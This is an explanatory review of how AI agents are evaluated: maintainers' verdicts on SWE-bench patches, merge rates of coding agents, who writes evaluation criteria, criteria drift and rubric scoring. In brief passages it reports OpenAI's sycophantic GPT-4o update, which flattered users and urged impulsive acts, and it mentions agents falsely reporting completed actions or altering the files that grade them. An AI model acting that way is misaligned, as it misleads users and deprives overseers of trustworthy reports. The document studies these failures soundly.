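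METR also thinks that better prompting could fix many of the problems with style and conventions. That seems likely, since an instruction to follow the project's style guide is easy to add. It is less clear that prompting would help with patches that break other code. Prompting may improve the work, but it doesn't make the tests a better measure of quality. If a new prompt doubled the share of patches that maintainers accepted, the SWE-bench score would still stay the same as long as the code behaved as before.

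The reviewers worked without continuous integration, the system that automatically runs a project's tests and style checks on every proposed change. METR couldn't keep it running for old versions of the projects, so it told the maintainers that the patches had passed a test-based grader. Some maintainers may have rejected code they would have accepted with more reassurance, but style checks could also have exposed faults they missed. The human patches went through the same review, so the adjustment removes any effect that fell equally on people and agents, but not one that favoured either group. For example, if maintainers recognised some human patches and judged them more leniently, the 68% is too high and the adjusted gap is too large.

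Review standards may change as agents write and review more code. If agents also maintain the code, people may care less about whether they can read it easily. METR considered a similar possibility in 2025 and thought it somewhat unlikely, because documentation and tidy code become more useful as a project grows. Complaints about verbosity might seem outdated in a few years, but failing to fix the bug will still be a good reason to reject a patch.

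METR only partly tested its assumption that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. Maintainers reviewed 31 failed patches, covering 27 issues, and found valid patches for only one issue. But these patches weren't a random sample, and OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark found many tests that reject good solutions. About 42% of attempts failed the tests. If maintainers would have accepted a fifth of those, the adjusted gap would halve to about 12 points. Maintainers would still have rejected many of the patches that passed, which is what matters for whether practitioners would accept passing work.

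The study covers three large, mature projects with high standards, and a small company writing a tool for its own staff may accept much rougher code. METR suspects that benchmarks in other fields have similar gaps but didn't test any. The newest model in the study is Claude Sonnet 4.5, and agents have improved a great deal since then. As of mid-November 2026, METR's *Notes*, its list of shorter research updates, included no repeat of the study with newer models, so the size of the gap for current agents is unknown.

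### Merge rates in live projects

GitHub records avoid some of these problems because they show maintainers' actual decisions about code they would be responsible for. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by five coding agents. Projects had merged 71.5% of them and closed 21.6% without merging, and 6.9% were still open.

This looks much better than METR's result, but the average depends heavily on one agent. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) gives the breakdown for the same number of pull requests:

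| Agent | Pull requests merged | Share of its pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 18,004 | 82.6% |
| Cursor | 1,005 | 65.2% |
| Claude Code | 271 | 59.0% |
| Devin | 2,595 | 53.8% |
| GitHub Copilot | 2,139 | 43.0% |

Codex submitted 21,799 of the pull requests. Without it, the merge rate for the other four together is 51%.

Merge rates also varied by type of work. Projects merged 84% of documentation changes but 64% of bug fixes and 55% of changes meant to make a program faster. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) reports a similar merge rate of 65.0% for bug fixes, the category closest to SWE-bench's tasks. That rate again varied widely by agent, from 42.4% for Copilot to 81.6% for Codex.

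A merge doesn't always mean that a careful reviewer approved the code. The median decision on Codex's pull requests took less than an hour, compared with 13 hours for Copilot and 9 for Devin. Codex may have written better code or done simpler jobs, or the people who requested its changes may often have merged them themselves with little review. A maintainer may also merge a patch after correcting it. Conversely, a project can close a good pull request because somebody else has already fixed the problem.

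The agents didn't face the same reviewers either. According to *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), projects that used Cursor had more GitHub stars on average than those that used other agents, which suggests they were more popular. The ranking in the table may partly reflect where people used each agent and what they asked it to do.

Live merge rates show that projects accept much of the code that agents write under ordinary conditions, where people choose the tasks and can ask for revisions. This supports METR's caution against reading its result as a limit on what agents can do. The rates are much less useful for judging how well tests work as criteria. That would require each pull request's test results, along with a merge decision from reviewers who hadn't asked for the change.

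### Work that has no test to pass

Bug fixes are a favourable case for engineer-designed criteria, because a test can at least check how the program behaves. For some other work, the practitioner's opinion is the only score available. METR included such work in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026). The report found that models are still improving rapidly on tasks whose results a program can check.

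The results were weaker where success depended on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, describes two such tasks. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems for METR's researchers to score, and METR's employees considered none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

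METR's researchers design evaluations professionally and would have used any good ones the model produced, so they were judging as both practitioners and users. Their verdict suggests that a model can do very well on checkable programming tasks and still produce nothing that experts want in a related kind of work. But it is hard to tell how bad a result of zero is without knowing how many human-designed evaluations the same staff would have called useful. In the maintainer study, the 47 human patches provided that comparison.

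## Who should write the criteria

Maintainers rejected many patches that had passed every test. One remedy would be for the people who judge such work in practice to write the criteria, but developers often write them instead, fitting the task in around building the product.

### Current practice

While building AlphaEval, Lu and colleagues surveyed 27 companies with AI products. At 19 of them (70.4%), developers tested the product as a side task. Five had dedicated testers, and three waited to hear from users after release. Seven companies had no explicit criteria, and nine relied on inspecting a small set of sample cases by hand. Seventeen reported low confidence that each new version was better than the last, and two reported no confidence.

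All 27 companies had ties to one startup accelerator, but large companies have similar problems. *Results-Actionability Gap* (Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study of teams at Microsoft, in which 46.5% reported choosing their metrics ad hoc. The accelerator survey also asked who does the testing, which isn't quite the same as who writes the criteria. But where a company has no written criteria, whoever runs the tests decides what counts as good.

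*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2025 survey of people who build agents. Among 31 respondents who described how they evaluate a deployed agent, 74% had domain experts, operators or end users check its outputs, while 52% used an automated judge and 42% used fixed rules. Respondents could name several methods. The researchers also interviewed 20 teams, and 15 of them had no fixed set of test tasks and relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, which give two versions to different users and compare the results.

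A person can check outputs without writing any criteria. One team's agent recommends repairs to live computer systems, and an engineer decides whether to carry them out. This review protects the company today, but unless somebody writes down the engineer's standards, the developers can't test the next version against them.

Van der Maden and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners in fields such as healthcare, law and education. Some relied on "vibe checks", in which someone tries the product and judges whether its answers feel right. The researchers argue that teams need such informal judgement because models are unpredictable, and want to help them make it more systematic.

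### Criteria from experts, lay users and models

*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher et al., 2026) compared the criteria that different groups write for the same tasks. The criteria came from five dietitians, five mathematics teachers, five people who had received nutrition advice, five who had received help with mathematics, and five language models.

Each participant saw three chatbot prompts, such as a question about diet and Crohn's disease or a request for a hint on a half-solved equation. They spent about 10 minutes per prompt writing criteria for a good answer. They then read three chatbot answers and spent about 15 minutes revising and adding criteria.

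| Task | Expert | Lay user | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advise on a breakfast cereal | Recommend cereals with under 20% of the daily value for added sugar and at least 10% for fibre and protein | List every ingredient and all the nutrition facts | Assess the added sugar and its possible effects |
| Advise on weight loss | Leave out specific diets, such as ketogenic ones | Give examples of foods high in protein and low in sugar | Advise against harmful or unsustainable diets |
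| Respond to a student's mistake | Tell the student that they divided when they should have subtracted | Point out anything wrong and ask questions that re-teach it | Use correct notation and step-by-step calculations |

The dietitians wrote no criteria about whether a patient could understand the advice until they had seen some answers, and then they wrote an average of 4.2 each. The teachers likewise wrote none about layout at first, then an average of 1.8 each after seeing answers. Lay users thought of layout from the start, but they never wrote a criterion about whether a diet was safe or whether an explanation got the mathematical concepts right.

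The models' criteria mostly restated the request. Before seeing any answers, the models wrote twice as many criteria about dietary information as the dietitians did (an average of 10.0 each, against 5.0). But they wrote none about asking the patient follow-up questions, while the dietitians wrote an average of 2.6 each. Dietitians know that good advice depends on the patient's history and preferences, which the request may not mention.

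The models were also easily influenced by the answers they read. One answer recommended diets that a dietitian considered harmful, and she added a criterion to exclude them. After reading the answers, the average number of criteria about diet safety rose from 1.2 to 2.0 per dietitian but fell from 1.2 to 0.2 per model. In another case, a model's criterion called for the answer to explain the glycemic index, a measure of how quickly a food raises blood sugar, while a dietitian wanted the term left out.

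With five participants in each group, the averages are rough. The models date from 2024 or earlier and got only minimal instructions, so a current model with a better prompt might do much better. Szymanski and colleagues didn't test whether any group's criteria led to more accurate scores, so their results don't show whose criteria are best. They do show what each group tends to think of, which is useful for deciding whom to ask.

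### Criteria drift

The dietitians' new interest in readability is an example of criteria drift, in which people change their criteria as they look at outputs. The term comes from *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar et al., 2024), a study of nine practitioners using a tool for writing automatic checks. In the sample task, a language model had to pick out up to three well-known entities, such as people or companies, from each of 100 tweets. Participants graded its answers as good or bad, and the tool searched for checks that agreed with their grades.

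Participants needed criteria to grade answers, but grading was also how they worked out what their criteria were. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad answer, and the same five also reinterpreted existing criteria. Two participants at first required every entity to be a proper noun. After seeing many answers in which only some were, they wanted to accept an answer if most of them were.

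People who agreed on the wording of a criterion could still mean different things by it. Participants wanted no hashtags in the answers. One meant that the model shouldn't pick out Nike from "#Nike" at all, while another wanted "Nike" without the symbol. The tool gave both the same check, which looked for the symbol and matched only the second person's grades.

Anyone who fixes a specification in advance has to foresee the failures and settle the borderline cases without seeing any. Suppose a shop requires its agent to get the customer's confirmation before changing an order. In the first transcripts, the agent asks for confirmation 12 times, once for each item. It meets the requirement, but the shop realises it wanted one confirmation for the whole order. A different model may then make different mistakes that require another revision. Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria ever settle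 completely, and compare the process to the way teachers revise a marking scheme as they read more students' work.

A study of nine practitioners working on tweets for up to 40 minutes can show that criteria drift, but not how far they drift over months of work. Drift also isn't always an improvement. The participants who relaxed the rule about proper nouns may have learned that it was too strict, or they may have got used to the model's mistakes. Szymanski and colleagues have a similar worry, because all their groups' criteria became more alike after the groups read the same answers. They recommend asking experts for criteria before showing them any outputs, to record what the experts wanted before the model influenced them.

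Drift also makes scores from different dates hard to compare. To correct for this, *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) had scientists rate AI-generated research ideas in two waves, along with a control idea whose ratings showed how their standards had moved. If a scientist's rating of the AI's ideas rises from 6 to 7 but their rating of the control rises from 5 to 6, subtracting the change in the control leaves no improvement.

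### Twelve weeks with a chatbot team

*Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) studies a team that tried to give experts a larger role. Szymanski spent 12 weeks with three developers at a US university who were building a chatbot to advise lecturers on teaching. The experts were teaching consultants and others connected with the university's teaching centre.

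The developers first drafted criteria from advice they found online but judged them too generic. The project manager guessed that criteria written without experts would get the team to six out of ten and that expert help could raise this to about nine. The team then held three 90-minute workshops, each with two paid experts, to revise the draft.

The experts made the criteria more descriptive, but some found the task confusing. They were supposed to improve the instructions for an automated judge but kept slipping into judging the chatbot. One expert wanted to see the criteria beforehand to have time to relate them to their own work. Another wanted to edit a criterion and immediately see how the judge's score changed. The team couldn't show this during the workshops, so the experts made only minor edits.

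Experts also tired of writing sample conversations with a simulated lecturer, and one could manage only two or three at a time before the questions became repetitive. They found grading whole conversations and justifying each rating so tedious that the developers took it over. The developers felt they had learned from the workshops how an expert would apply the criteria. A team in this position could check this by having an expert and a developer grade the same 20 conversations separately.

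The developers also changed which criteria counted. If most scores on a criterion were perfect, the technical lead suspected it wasn't important and tried another that might separate the models better. This makes sense for choosing between two models, but it could remove an essential safeguard. A chatbot that never reveals what a lecturer said in confidence would get a perfect score for confidentiality, but if that criterion were dropped, a leak by a later version might go unnoticed.

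Some experts worried about what would happen to their knowledge. One described the system as trying to take their job while they gave it "all my tips and tricks". They took part partly because they trusted the university, and would have been less comfortable helping a commercial company. The researchers recommend telling experts exactly how the team will use their contributions, and considering credit or a licence that limits that use. The study covered one small team over one summer, but a company that asks outside experts to write criteria for a product it will sell can expect stronger objections.

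### Evidence from agents

The studies by Szymanski and by Shankar focus more on models' written replies to requests than on agents. An agent also takes actions, and judging them can mean reading a transcript of several hundred steps. Experts may therefore tire sooner, and engineers may be better at finding faults that appear only in the transcript.

The evidence from agents is thinner, but it shows criteria drift. Several of the companies that worked with Lu and colleagues raised their standards during the project because the agents had improved. *Online Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes an automated judge that interacts with an agent in its environment and notes anything odd. In one case, the agent asked the same question after every action, a clear fault that none of the criteria covered. The designers used such notes to add criteria during development.

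None of these studies compared how well criteria written by engineers, experts and users for the same agent predicted good results. Without that comparison, the choice of who should write the criteria depends on what each group is likely to know and what mistakes it is likely to make.

### The case for engineers

Engineers can turn preferences into criteria that a grader can check. Participants in the nutrition and mathematics study often had clear preferences but struggled to state them precisely. An engineer would ask what "clear advice" means and how two graders could reach the same answer. The automatic checks engineers write also take few resources to run and give consistent results.

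Engineers also know how agents fail. A dietitian probably wouldn't think to check whether an agent had really booked an appointment it reported booking, or whether the agent could alter the file used to grade it. Engineers also need criteria that help them fix faults. Van der Maden and colleagues found that teams often collected evaluation results but couldn't tell whether a failure came from the prompt, the document search or the model, a problem they call the results-actionability gap. An expert's verdict that a report is poor doesn't help much to find the cause, but checking which documents the agent retrieved might.

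There is some evidence that checks work better when engineers choose the criteria than when a model does everything. Shankar and colleagues tried two ways of writing checks for 100 product descriptions, 49 of which they had judged bad. A fully automatic tool wrote nine checks that together caught 49% of the bad descriptions. When the researchers chose the criteria themselves, four checks caught 73%. Both sets wrongly rejected 39% of the good descriptions, so neither was very accurate. In a second test, on medical transcripts, choosing the criteria by hand reduced the number of checks but didn't catch more bad outputs.

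The main objection to engineers writing the criteria is that they may not notice what is missing. The developers of the teaching chatbot at least recognised that their criteria were generic. A team that didn't recognise this would have no reason to doubt a high score. Engineers who build the agent also benefit from a high score, so they have a reason, even if unconscious, to prefer criteria that the agent can meet.

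The objection is weaker for coding agents, because engineers are also the practitioners and often the users. But their expertise isn't enough if they wrote the criteria for another purpose. Programmers wrote the tests in SWE-bench, and maintainers still rejected patches that passed them.

### The case for experts

Domain experts know what a competent colleague would do without being told. They can often state these expectations before the agent produces anything, as the dietitians did when they set limits for sugar and fibre. They also consider consequences that a user won't see for years, and they can tell a serious fault from mere untidiness.

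Experts' time is expensive, but a harder problem is that their criteria differ. One dietitian's criterion for the patient with Crohn's disease set daily fluid intake in ounces at half their weight in pounds. A program could easily check this, but a clinic would first want to know whether other dietitians use the same rule.

Reviewers differ even when they share a rubric. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied an agent that conducts video job interviews. Reviewers scored 2,611 recordings between March and August 2026, using a list that included interruptions, delays and sound quality. Two reviewers who scored the same batches differed by 0.79 standard deviations on the overall index.

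The stricter reviewer joined in May and scored about half of each later batch. That would have lowered the average score by about 0.4 standard deviations if the agent had stayed the same. The raw scores levelled off, and the company could have concluded that the agent had stopped improving. After correcting for the reviewers' strictness, Zhang and Esposito found that the index had risen by 0.53 standard deviations over the period. They could make this correction only because the reviewers' work overlapped. A company that replaces one expert with another between two versions can't tell whether the new expert or the new version changed the score.

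### The case for users

End users know whether they can understand the result, whether it fits the rest of their day and whether they will use it. Asking them also costs relatively little if a company already runs usability tests, and Szymanski and colleagues suggest collecting users' criteria during those tests.

But users may approve of something that is bad for them. OpenAI had this problem with an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. It released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it on 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model sycophantic, so that it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

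During training, OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

The update generally did well on OpenAI's automated evaluations, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and hadn't identified sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

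OpenAI published no figures and had made several changes at once, so the episode doesn't show how much harm the thumbs-up reward did alone. The testers were also the company's own model designers rather than, say, psychologists. But users clearly can like answers that are bad for them, particularly when they rate one answer at a time. Customers would probably also give excellent ratings to a customer-service agent that granted every refund.

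User feedback also helped reveal the problem once the update was public. Users are therefore a good source of criteria and warnings, but their immediate approval shouldn't be enough to pass an agent. OpenAI has since committed to blocking a release over concerns about a model's behaviour even when the A/B tests look good.

### Dividing the work for one agent

One team that Pan and colleagues interviewed has an agent that helps clinicians get an insurer's approval for a patient's treatment. It looks up the patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary and identifies risks. A team building such an agent could adapt the staged process that Szymanski and colleagues propose, which they haven't yet tested in practice, and divide the work as follows.

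1. *Before the agent has produced anything*, two or three clinicians and a specialist in insurance approvals write criteria from a description of the task. They might require the request to cite the test result that justifies the treatment, and the agent to ask the clinician if that result is missing. They also decide which failures are unacceptable.

2. *While building the checks*, the engineers have a language model list every explicit requirement in the insurer's rules, and they look for any that the experts missed. They add criteria for technical faults, such as reporting that a request was sent when the insurer's system rejected it. They can ask an expert to make a vague criterion clearer, but they can't drop one because it is hard to automate. A person checks those.

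3. *After the first trial runs*, the experts read the agent's work on about 30 past cases and revise the criteria. The engineers keep the old version, record the reason for each change and grade the earlier work again. If an expert wants to relax a criterion, a colleague who hasn't seen the outputs gives a second opinion, in case the first has merely got used to a fault.

4. *During usability tests*, the clinic's staff add criteria about matters such as how long a request takes to check and whether they can see where each fact came from. They don't decide whether the medical argument is sound. The team also talks to a few patients, who never use the agent but have to wait if it makes a mistake.

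5. *Before release*, the clinicians decide whether the results are good enough. If one of them thinks that something is wrong but can't yet say what, the team delays the release and looks into it.

6. *After release*, an automated judge sends the cases it is least sure about to an expert, along with a random sample of the rest. The team Pan and colleagues interviewed already does this, partly because it may learn of a mistake only when money has been lost or a patient's approval is late. The experts also regrade a few old cases each month, so that the engineers can tell a change in the agent from a change in the reviewers. When the experts find a new kind of failure, they write a criterion for it before the engineers test the next version.

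## How expert judgement becomes a rubric

Most practitioners judge work as a whole rather than from a list of criteria. A senior accountant checking a junior's report reads it, forms an overall view and gives her reasons if asked. To judge thousands of an agent's attempts by her standards, evaluators can either collect many such views or turn her reasons into criteria that other people and programs can apply.

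*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, distinguishes three forms of judgement. A holistic judgement gives one verdict on the whole work. An analytic rubric scores several qualities separately, such as accuracy and clarity. An atomic rubric breaks these down into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a report gives the date of the last audit.

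Splitting an expert's judgement into separate criteria preserves the reasons for it. A developer can see which criteria an agent fails, and two graders can see where they disagree. But a list of criteria leaves out faults that its author didn't think of. It also leaves out how parts of the work fit together. For example, a cautious sales forecast and an ambitious hiring plan may each be reasonable, but not in the same report. The expert's sense of how serious each fault is also gets lost, unless the criteria are weighted to reflect it.

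### Comparing whole pieces of work

GDPval has experts judge work as a whole instead of scoring it against separate criteria. A grader from the relevant occupation receives the request and its files, then ranks two or more unlabelled pieces of work. Patwardhan and colleagues ran each model three times on each of 220 tasks and had three experts compare each result with a human professional's work. This required 1,980 comparisons per model, each taking more than an hour on average.

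The graders didn't always judge blind. The researchers removed model names from the files but did not change the style, and Grok's outputs sometimes included its name.

Graders could take anything into account, including structure, style and relevance, and they wrote down their reasons. Claude Opus 4.1 had the best overall result and did especially well on appearance, such as slide layout, while GPT-5 did especially well on accuracy. A firm that cares mainly about correct figures might prefer GPT-5, but the overall result wouldn't show why, because it combines appearance and accuracy in whatever proportions the graders used. Comparisons are also only relative, so an agent's report can beat a poor human one and still be too poor for any client to use.

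### A report that scores 80% and is useless

Suppose an agent has to forecast a bakery chain's cash for the next 13 weeks. Report A is thorough, but it enters a £60,000 loan repayment as money coming in. It shows £70,000 in the bank in week six, when the company will really be £50,000 short and unable to pay its staff. Report B has the right balances and little else. An accountant has written this rubric:

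| Criterion | Weight | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly balances are correct | 5 | No | Yes |
| Includes every customer payment due | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| Includes all bills and wages | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| States its assumptions | 3 | Yes | No |
| Shows what happens if customers pay late | 3 | Yes | No |
| Has formulas that the reader can edit | 3 | Yes | No |
| Gives a source for each figure | 2 | Yes | No |
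| Has a clear summary | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Total | 25 | 20 (80%) | 14 (56%) |

An accountant comparing the two reports would choose B, because she could add the missing parts in an afternoon. Yet A scores far higher on the rubric, even though she gave correct balances the highest weight. B would score higher than A only if that weight were above 11, and the weight would have to be even higher if the rubric had more minor criteria.

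A mandatory criterion solves this problem directly. The score becomes

score = g × (points earned ÷ points available),

where g is 1 if the work meets every mandatory criterion and 0 otherwise. If correct balances are mandatory, A scores 0 and B keeps its 56%. Good formatting can no longer make up for a wrong balance.

A mandatory criterion works only if somebody thought to write it. If the accountant had asked only whether the report contained weekly balances, A would have scored 100%. One remedy is to ask a human expert a final question, such as whether she would send the report to the client. This restores part of the overall judgement.

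The scoring formula should apply the rule, because a judge asked for an overall verdict may ignore it. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests how well rubrics guide the choice between two answers. In one case it describes, the rubric required complete replacement code. The automated judge noted that one answer failed this requirement but still chose it for its better explanation.

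### Mandatory criteria in use

*OfficeTown* (Wei, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports both a weighted score and a pass-or-fail result for 406 office tasks from simulated organisations. Critical, major, minor and optional criteria are weighted in the ratio 25:13:7:3, and a criterion is critical if failing it makes the work essentially unusable. An agent passes a task only if it meets every required criterion that applies.

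| Model | Weighted score | Tasks passed | Tasks with a critical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.4% | 74.4% | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 76.1% | 39.4% | 53.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.5% | 50.7% | 41.4% |

Terra beats Claude on the weighted score but passes fewer tasks. Claude's weighted score is low partly because 14 tasks counted as zero when the evaluation itself failed. Leaving them out would raise its score only to about 70%, still below Terra's. A company with staff to finish incomplete work might reasonably prefer Terra, while one that wants to use the results as they are should prefer Claude.

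Mandatory criteria make a benchmark stricter than it may look. About two thirds of OfficeTown's criteria, or almost eight per task, are critical, meaning that work must meet all of them to pass. On a task with eight critical criteria, a grader that wrongly failed 2% of the criteria an agent had met would reject about 15% of flawless work, if its mistakes were independent. Experts therefore need to label a criterion critical only if failing it would make the work unusable.

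Some rubrics call a criterion "mandatory" but deduct only part of the score when a response fails it. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for agents that write research reports, calls a criterion mandatory if its weight is 4 or 5 on a scale from −5 to 5, then adds up the weights as usual. In a typical rubric of 26 criteria with an average weight of 3, a report that failed one mandatory criterion would lose about 6% of the score.

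### Rubrics written by experts

Physicians wrote a separate rubric for each health conversation in HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark. *RubricRAG* (Dhole, 2026) reprints an example in which a woman in labour at a small rural health post with no surgical unit asks what to do if there are complications. An answer earns 10 points for advising her to work with the staff to arrange immediate transport. It loses 10 if it suggests manoeuvres she could not perform on herself, and another 10 if it recommends pulling hard on the baby's head when the shoulders are stuck.

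These criteria clearly come from people who can picture the situation, but the scoring has the same weakness as in the accountant's rubric. The positive criteria total 75 points, and the score is the points earned divided by 75. An answer that met all of them but also recommended pulling on the head would lose 10 points and score 65 out of 75, or 87%.

Two of the criteria also appear to conflict. An answer earns 7 points for saying that light pressure may help a prolonged labour, and loses 10 for advising light abdominal pressure to stimulate contractions.

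Physicians' own answers score surprisingly low on these rubrics. In Dhole's sample of 300 conversations, a small automated judge gave them an average of 37% of the available points. This is possibly because physicians list everything a good answer might contain when they write a rubric, but choose only the few most important things when they answer a patient. If so, the criteria describe an ideal that physicians don't apply in their daily work.

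Even a good criterion needs a grader who applies it as the expert would. Researchers often measure this with macro F1. For each verdict, such as "met" or "not met", F1 combines how often the grader is right when it gives that verdict with how often it gives that verdict when it should. Macro F1 is the average across verdicts. Sharma and colleagues cite a macro F1 of 0.709 for HealthBench's automated grading. On their own benchmark, three automated judges scored between 0.72 and 0.76 against human graders when the only verdicts were "met" and "not met".

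When the judges could also choose "partially satisfied", agreement fell to between 0.53 and 0.57. Sharma and colleagues conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity. Part of the drop is expected, because random guessing scores about 0.5 with two equally common verdicts and 0.33 with three, but agreement is still weaker with three verdicts after adjusting for this. Adding the third verdict didn't change the ranking of the three agents tested, but it raised every agent's score by six to eight points.

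The wording of the criteria also affected agreement. Adding short examples in brackets raised it by one to three points, while having a language model rewrite and expand the criteria lowered it by about 20 points.

Turning expert judgement into rubrics takes a lot of human time. ResearchRubrics took more than 2,800 hours for 101 prompts, or about 28 hours per prompt. Its "experts" had strong scientific or technical backgrounds and chose topics they knew, but they weren't necessarily specialists in each field.

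Wei and colleagues reduced the work by having a language model draft the OfficeTown rubrics and asking 71 domain experts to check them. The experts reviewed 32,274 criteria for 1,051 candidate tasks and made 3,842 recommendations to edit, remove, merge or split them, about 12 for every 100 criteria. This may mean that most of the drafts were good, or that people tend to accept text that is already written. Sharma and colleagues had people write every criterion from scratch to avoid that tendency.

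The experts could also point out missing requirements, but they assessed the tasks and rubrics, not the agents' work. Their review is good evidence that the criteria are sensible, but it doesn't show that a high score matches an expert's verdict on the finished product. The researchers also changed and selected criteria afterwards without further human review.

### Human rubrics against generated ones

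A model can write a rubric in seconds, but automated judges are more accurate with human-written ones. Chen and colleagues cite an average improvement of 27% in accuracy. The figure comes from RubricBench, which contains 1,147 pairs of answers with a record of which answer people preferred. Zhang and colleagues had automated judges choose between the answers and changed only the rubric. DeepSeek-v3.2 agreed with the human preference 57.8% of the time with rubrics it had written itself and 84.9% with human ones, so the 27% is a difference in percentage points. Across seven judges, the gain ranged from 22 to 28 points.

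One question in the benchmark asks what the savings will be on "120000 for 30 year" but gives no interest rate. The human rubric requires the answer to request the rate. The generated rubric checks the calculation, so it passes an answer that invents a 3% rate and fails one that requests the missing number.

Human evaluators were also less accurate with generated criteria. On a sample of 100 pairs, they were right 92% of the time with human-written rubrics and 61% with rubrics written by Gemini. This suggests that the main problem was the criteria rather than the judges' ability to apply them.

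The gap may be smaller on ordinary work, because the researchers chose hard pairs, such as those where the worse answer was longer or better formatted. The nine people who wrote the human rubrics had experience evaluating language models, and some were doctoral candidates in computer science, so the result is better evidence for the value of careful human criteria than for the value of professional expertise.

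Models can also learn to write better criteria. *Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) started from 36,591 examples in which people had preferred one answer to another. A model proposed criteria that separated the preferred answers from the rejected ones, and the method kept and weighted those that predicted people's choices. It then focused on the pairs those criteria got wrong. For each new prompt, it selected six criteria from the collection. With these criteria, the judge's accuracy on RubricBench was 82.8%, compared with 59.0% using its own rubrics and 83.1% using human ones. The gap between human and learned rubrics was wider on safety questions, where accuracy was 92.5% with human rubrics and 83.8% with learned ones.

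The large gap is therefore not a fixed limit on what models can do. But the method still relies on thousands of human choices between answers. These choices are quick when the answers are short. At GDPval's rate of an hour per comparison, the same number would take more than 36,000 hours.

Human-written rubrics don't always do better than model-written ones. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) compared three kinds of rubric for research questions in pairwise matches. Human-written rubrics won 28% of their matches, ordinary model-written rubrics won 40%, and rubrics from the paper's own method won 70%.

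### Do the two kinds of rubric reward the same answers?

Dhole scored physicians' answers to 300 HealthBench conversations twice, once with the physicians' rubrics and once with generated ones. Dhole then compared the two resulting rankings by rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

| How the model learned to write rubrics | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 0.33 |
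| Instructions only | 0.43 |
| Training on physicians' rubrics | 0.46 |
| Random examples in the prompt | 0.47 |
| Examples from similar conversations in the prompt | 0.50 to 0.55 |

Physicians' rubrics for similar conversations helped most, so a team that can afford only a few hundred expert rubrics may get more from them by using them as examples. All the generated rubrics came from Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model, and some of its mistakes were basic. In the rubric it wrote for the woman in labour from instructions alone, it gave negative points for good behaviour, such as −4 for an answer that "does not downplay the urgency". If a grader applies the points literally, an answer that does everything right earns 17 points, loses 17 and scores zero. An engineer could have found that fault quickly, and fixing it might well improve the correlation.

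A correlation also can't show what would happen if someone revised an answer to satisfy the generated rubric. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (Skalnes, Price and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 105 HealthBench questions. GPT-5.6-Terra answered each question, then edited its answer to meet every criterion in a generated rubric, changing as little as possible. The researchers scored the edited answer with the physicians' rubric. They subtracted the number of physicians' criteria it newly failed from the number it newly met, and divided the result by the number the original answer had failed. If the original had failed ten criteria, and the edit fixed two but broke one other, the gain would be 10%.

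Rubrics written by Claude Opus 5 produced a statistically significant gain of 11%, while those from Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash produced no significant gain. When the researchers instead had the model edit its answers to fail every generated criterion, the answers no longer met 55% to 70% of the physicians' criteria they had met before. A team could therefore use a generated rubric to detect that a new version has become much worse, but the rubrics were of little help in improving good answers. That weakness matters most if a developer trains an agent on the rubric.

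The warning may be less impressive than it looks, since an answer that fails every criterion on one sensible list will probably fail many on any other. The physicians' rubrics are also an imperfect standard, because a physician's answer outscored a deliberately poor one on them only about 60% of the time. Editing answers to meet all the physicians' criteria did little to raise their scores on the generated rubrics, so each kind of rubric contained criteria that the other lacked.

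### When experts disagree

GDPval's experts agreed with each other in 71% of comparisons, and an automated grader that OpenAI trained to imitate them agreed with an expert in 66%. The reasons the experts disagree determine whether 71% is a ceiling for any grader, and therefore whether this one is almost as good as a person.

Suppose each comparison has two options and one right answer, and every expert picks it with probability p, independently of the others. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

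p² + (1 − p)² = 0.71,

which gives p of about 0.82. A perfect grader would then agree with an expert 82% of the time, so 71% is not a ceiling on agreement with an expert. It is the level that a grader reaches if it is as accurate as one expert. On the same assumptions, an automated grader with 66% agreement is right about 75% of the time, seven points less often than an expert. A majority vote of three experts would be right about 92% of the time, so it would be a much better standard for checking the grader.

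But the experts would also agree 71% of the time if none of them made mistakes and their standards differed, so that in every comparison 82% preferred one piece of work and 18% preferred the other. There would then be no right answer, and a majority vote would only show which standard was more common. A grader trained to match the majority would consistently mark down work that a minority of competent professionals prefer.

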